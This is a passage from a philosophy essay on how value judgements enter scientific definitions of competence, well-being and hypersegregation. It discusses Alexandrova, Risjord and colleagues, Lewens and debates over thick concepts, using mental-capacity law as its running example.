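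Peters suggests that researchers could adopt the majority's definition or report how many people hold each view. Reporting the figures does not require researchers to endorse a view, because anyone can accept that 69 per cent of this sample would object to the blunt answer. But the figures alone cannot settle whether a test should mark that answer right or wrong, and adopting the majority's definition means deciding that the majority should set the standard.

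A researcher could also try to cover every view, with a separate conditional for each. Alexandrova thinks this is impossible, since religions and philosophers have also identified well-being with knowledge of God, states of meditation and much else. The same problem arises for moral competence. A researcher could score people's reasoning by its concern for justice, for care, for loyalty to family, or for Alston's principle of racial destiny. Leaving out racial destiny because it is vile would be a moral judgement. Peters replies that a researcher can choose a definition because nobody has studied it yet, which is an epistemic reason. But if that were the only reason, researchers would study racial destiny before justice or care. Nagel's own view that values may guide the choice of what to study gives Peters a better reply.

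Alexandrova is also too pessimistic about cases where people disagree only about how much weight to give each ability. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities, so no weighting could put GPT-4 ahead. People who want to add an eleventh ability, such as bringing up a child, could still dispute that ranking.

Scientists could instead establish the facts and leave the definition to philosophers or democratic decision-makers. English law on mental capacity works somewhat like this, since Parliament wrote the test, psychiatrists give evidence and judges decide. Alexandrova objects that scientists must keep making value judgements after the definition is chosen. Researchers who study "authentic" happiness must decide what is authentic, and those who study children must decide which kinds of parental involvement are healthy. Likewise, because the law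 requires a patient to "use or weigh" information, C's psychiatrists had to decide for themselves whether giving no weight to a good prognosis was a way of weighing it or a failure to weigh it.

Alexandrova's main complaint is that this arrangement wastes what scientists have learned about values by studying facts. She is less concerned about whether it is practical, because a laboratory could employ an ethicist. Developmental psychologists, for example, regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they know how institutions harm orphans. Peters answers that whoever chooses the definition can and should take this knowledge into account. That seems right, since a psychiatrist who has heard many recovered patients disown their earlier refusals can tell a judge, who can then decide what follows. But Peters's answer does not remove the recurring judgements. If the definition is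 incomplete, the assessor has to complete it, even if someone else was supposed to settle the values.

Peters also suggests that defining a concept might happen before science begins, in which case a mixed claim would not make the science itself value-laden. This depends on what we call "science", which Peters thinks is partly a value judgement. The answer makes little difference to a patient whose refusal the hospital has overridden, because she can object to the definition whoever wrote it.

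### Two dangers and three rules

Imposition is one of two dangers of mixed claims that Alexandrova describes. It occurs when scientists build into their claims a view that the people they study have good reason to reject. For example, some economists proposed to measure a nation's well-being by the balance of its citizens' positive and negative emotions, but citizens might think that trust, kindness or justice matters too. A school in the Kenyan village would run the same risk if it ranked children only by their scores on vocabulary tests and abstract puzzles.

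Inattention occurs when scientists fail to notice that they have made a value judgement. Alexandrova quotes an economist at the British Treasury who insisted, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" A psychiatrist would make a similar mistake by assuming that weighing a risk means giving it the importance that doctors give it.

Peters thinks conditional claims already guard against both dangers. If researchers state their definition at the start and repeat it in their conclusions, readers will not overlook it. And researchers who never call one definition the best cannot impose it. The argument works better against inattention than against imposition. A publisher can state in the manual exactly what its test of social competence rewards, but an employer may still use the test to reject every candidate who speaks bluntly. The employer then imposes someone else's standard on them,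 although the publisher never endorsed it. Peters could reply that this is a moral fault in how people use the research, not a failure of objectivity.

Scientists may say that choosing a measure of well-being commits them to no view of what well-being is. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, a post about her 2017 book, Alexandrova replies that they have more responsibility than this suggests, because publishing research is a public act with special authority. Scientists who announce that happy workers are more productive should expect employers to use the finding to screen out miserable ones. This is a good reason to take care over what one measures and how one describes it, but it does not show that the finding about productivity is a value judgement.

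She proposes three rules for mixed claims:

- Bring the value judgements in methods and measures into the open.
- Check whether the finding holds whichever side of a disagreement about values is right.
- If it does not, consult the relevant parties about which definition to use.

Nagel thought that researchers should state their values, but warned that this "verges on being a counsel of perfection", since people are unaware of many of their assumptions. He relied more on criticism from other scientists. Alexandrova thinks general criticism is not enough, because scientists often choose measures for convenience and their critics may never ask about the values involved.

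Checking whether a finding holds under both definitions can avoid an argument about which is right. A patient who cannot remember the question long enough to answer it is incompetent by either doctor's definition. But a patient who understands that she will die and still refuses treatment may be competent by one definition and incompetent by the other. Alexandrova's example of a finding that depends on the definition is Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton's 2010 result that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Whether money makes people better off therefore depends on which of these counts as well-being.

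For such cases Alexandrova recommends organised public discussion. She models this partly on a consultation that the UK's Office for National Statistics held between 2010 and 2012. The Office published possible measures of national well-being and asked whether anything was missing and whether the balance between subjective and objective measures was right. The final measure included happiness and life satisfaction as well as life expectancy and education. Alexandrova would bring together scholars of the concept, the researchers who collect the data, the officials who use it, and a representative sample of the people the measure will affect.

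If the topic were mental capacity, that sample should include patients, some of whom would lack capacity by the current test. If the organisers excluded those patients as incompetent, they would be using the disputed standard to decide who may dispute it. They could invite former patients instead, but people who have recovered from anorexia may see the illness differently from people who still have it. Alexandrova grants that such exercises are expensive and may not work.

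Gost (2023), in *Representation-Affecting Claims*, supports public consultation but asks why the public should do this work when there are elected representatives. Representatives chose the legal standard for capacity, but their wording left the hardest cases open, so consulting patients could still be useful. Gost also points out that people disagree about what counts as a value judgement, which makes mixed claims hard to identify. In the dispute over AGI, for example, some critics see a value judgement in excluding physical skills, while others see only a choice of subject. Gost would instead try to identify definitions that make policymakers more likely to neglect people's "legitimate and relevant interests". This may only move the disagreement, since people also dispute which interests are legitimate.

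A definition that satisfied all three rules would still contain values, but Alexandrova claims that people would have reason to trust how those values came to be included. She calls this procedural objectivity.

### Testing a claim without sharing its values

If values help to define competence, testing claims about competence may depend on values too. Kevin Elliott, for example, wrote in 2022 that scientists who use concepts of this kind need to appeal partly to non-epistemic values when they assess hypotheses. Risjord, Khalifa and Millson (2025), in *Thick Concepts and Impartiality*, think this confuses definitions with indicators. A definition settles what a word applies to, while an indicator is a procedure, such as a questionnaire or a statistical index, that provides evidence about whether the definition fits a particular case.

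They illustrate this with hypersegregation, a concept the sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton introduced in 1989. Massey and Denton had distinguished five ways in which a minority's housing can be segregated, including how unevenly the group is spread across neighbourhoods and how close it lives to the city centre. They measured each on a scale from 0 to 1. A group is hypersegregated if it scores at least 0.6 on at least four of the five.

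One of the indices measures unevenness. For each neighbourhood, we take the difference between its share of the city's minority residents and its share of the city's white residents, ignoring minus signs. We then add up the differences and halve the total. Suppose a city has three neighbourhoods:

| Neighbourhood | Share of minority residents | Share of white residents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
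| North | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| East | 10% | 45% | 35 points |
| West | 10% | 45% | 35 points |

The differences add up to 140 points, so the index is 0.70. This means that 70 per cent of the minority residents would have to move for the two groups to be spread in the same way.

Values guided the definition of hypersegregation, since Massey and Denton chose its five dimensions partly because of the harm they do and thought that several together do further harm. In 2004, Rima Wilkes and John Iceland applied the definition to data from the 2000 census and found that black residents were hypersegregated in 29 metropolitan areas, Hispanic residents in two, and Asians and Native Americans in none. They did not need to share Massey and Denton's concern about harm, because someone who saw nothing wrong with segregation could have done the same calculations.

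Risjord and colleagues look for values at three stages of such a test: choosing the indices, collecting the data and calculating the results. They argue that the values behind the concept should play no part in any of them, because these values are unnecessary if they favour the most reliable procedure and harmful if they favour a less reliable one.

The argument is convincing for hypersegregation, and it should apply to any competence with an equally complete definition. If the law required a patient to recall four out of five listed risks after ten minutes, an assessor who despised the rule could still apply it correctly. "Use or weigh" has no such cut-off, so an assessor who decides that a patient has not weighed a risk may be deciding what counts as weighing as well as collecting evidence of it. Values then affect the test because the definition is incomplete, and collecting evidence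 more carefully will not prevent this.

Reliability also may not settle which indicator to use. Suppose two interviews for capacity have these error rates:

| | Wrongly passes, out of 100 patients without capacity | Wrongly fails, out of 100 patients with capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Interview A | 10 | 5 |
| Interview B | 5 | 10 |

Interviews A and B each make 15 mistakes in 200. Someone who cares most about protecting life will prefer Interview B, and someone who cares most about the right to refuse will prefer Interview A. The same values divide people over the definition of capacity. A researcher can avoid choosing by using both interviews and publishing both results, much as Wilkes and Iceland calculated 19 different indices, but a hospital that has to act on one verdict must choose.

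Alexandrova partly agrees with Risjord and colleagues. She accepts that once researchers have settled the definition, the methods and the amount of evidence they need, non-epistemic values should play no further part in whether they accept a hypothesis. But she argues that a definition can exclude some findings in advance. If a follower of Aristotle includes virtue in the definition of well-being, researchers who use it will never discover a flourishing sociopath. Similarly, if competence is defined as requiring a patient to give survival a minimum weight, researchers will never discover a competent patient who does not care whether she lives. They could still test impartially how many patients meet that definition, but if they reported that competent people always care about staying alive, they would only be repeating the definition.

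### Values as reasons for a definition

Heather Douglas's example of the dioxin experiments supports a role for values in judging doubtful evidence, but she thinks values must never themselves count as evidence. "Values are not evidence; wishing does not make it so," she wrote in 2009. Lewens (2025), in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, argues that this rule is too strict for some scientific work.

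Lewens first argues that moral argument is not a kind of wishing, because it follows rules about what is relevant. When scientists argue that they may use rats in a study, the benefits of the research and the animals' suffering are relevant, but the cuteness of rodents is not. Whether such an argument is good or bad therefore doesn't depend on what the person making it would like to be true.

He then considers whether a mixed claim needs moral support at all. Public Health England at first counted anyone who died after a positive test as a Covid-19 death, and later counted only deaths within 28 days of the test in its daily reports. An official explained that the agency had chosen the original method to avoid underestimating deaths. The definition therefore reflected a concern for public health, but counting the deaths that met it required no moral reasoning. So a claim can be mixed in Alexandrova's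 sense even if its content is entirely descriptive. Douglas could accept such claims and still insist that values are never evidence for them.

However, the purpose of some scientific papers is to argue for a definition. In 2012, Richard Frankham and colleagues asked how conservation biologists should define a species. One definition treats small, isolated populations as separate species once they have become recognisably different. Conservationists would then be reluctant to let these populations breed with one another, and inbreeding could weaken them. Frankham's team preferred a definition based on whether animals can interbreed, partly because it would do more to conserve biodiversity. The value judgement that biodiversity should be conserved therefore directly supports their choice of definition. In reply to anyone who denies that this is science, Lewens notes that scientists wrote the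 paper and a scientific journal published it.

Harcarik and colleagues' proposal to add an "ability to value" to the test of capacity is similar. It relies partly on the thought that a patient to whom nothing matters should not have to decide alone. This is a reason to include the ability in the definition of capacity, but it is not evidence that a particular patient lacks it. Someone assessing her could therefore accept everything Lewens says and still keep moral reasons out of the assessment.

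### Whether "competent" splits into a fact and an attitude

Nagel assumed that anyone who appraises a case can first characterize it without appraising it. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible for thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate.

Simon Blackburn agrees with Hare that a thick concept splits into a description and an attitude. Hare defended this view against Philippa Foot, who argued that if someone causes offence by showing a lack of respect, it follows that they are rude. Since calling someone rude condemns them, a condemnation would then follow from a plain fact. Hare replied that the same reasoning would commit people to attitudes they reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his reply with "lewd". If an open sexual display had to be lewd, and anything lewd had to be bad, nobody could notice such a display without condemning it. Hare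 concluded that people can accept the description without adopting the attitude.

On this view, a neutral assessor of competence needs to know what the standard requires but does not have to endorse it. A doctor who thinks the law protects foolish refusals of treatment too strongly can still report that a patient is legally competent.

McDowell and Williams doubt that the description would be enough, because an outsider relying on it could not predict what insiders will call chaste. But Williams allowed, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an anthropologist could follow how people use such a word without adopting their values, provided she could "grasp imaginatively" the point of it. An assessor who cares little for personal autonomy could presumably do the same with MacDonald's reasoning about C, and predict which patients he would find capable. So this view also lets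 someone use a standard without endorsing it, and excludes only an assessor who applies a checklist without understanding its purpose. The assessor can also remain neutral by saying that the court would find this patient competent. If she says without qualification that the patient *is* competent, her statement relies on the court's values, whether or not she shares them.

McDowell's claim about outsiders is difficult to test on the word "competent", because real assessors nearly always know why people want to distinguish competent patients from others. If a formula based on memory scores and symptoms matched every verdict on new patients, that would count against the claim. Failure to write such a formula would not prove that there is none, since people recognised water long before they knew it was H2O. A formula seems likely to work for patients who cannot remember the question, and less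 likely to work for patients like C.

Even if a concept can be separated into descriptive and evaluative parts, the evaluative part may help to determine what falls under it. For example, "competent" might mean "handles the information well enough". We could separate how a patient handles the information from whether that is good enough, but an assessor would need both to decide which patients are competent. Whether the descriptive part alone can settle that decision therefore matters more for neutrality than whether the two parts can be separated.

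Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the Stanford article, thinks speakers usually convey the evaluation by using thick words, but that it isn't part of what the words mean. Someone who rejects prudish attitudes may not want to call a show lewd or to deny that it is, because both remarks suggest that lewdness would be a fault. If badness were an ordinary part of what "lewd" means, the denial should not suggest this.

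On Väyrynen's view, a doctor who writes "competent" in a patient's notes need not be stating an evaluation. But a nurse who reads the notes will probably take the word as a reason to respect the patient's refusal, so a doctor who wants to stay neutral should also say which test the patient passed. The definition of competence may still rest on values, as the definition of a Covid-19 death did, even if those values aren't part of the word's meaning.

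The philosopher Matt Brown suspects that most philosophers of science tacitly assume that value judgements only express attitudes. In a passage Franco quotes in *Metaethics and Values in Science*, Brown traces the fear that values bring bias and wishful thinking to the idea that values have no cognitive standing. McDowell thinks that evaluations can state facts. If he is right, the second doctor might know that the patient is deciding badly, rather than just dislike her refusal. The doctor's verdict would then be true, but it would not be value-free, because it would still presuppose a judgement about the worth of staying alive.
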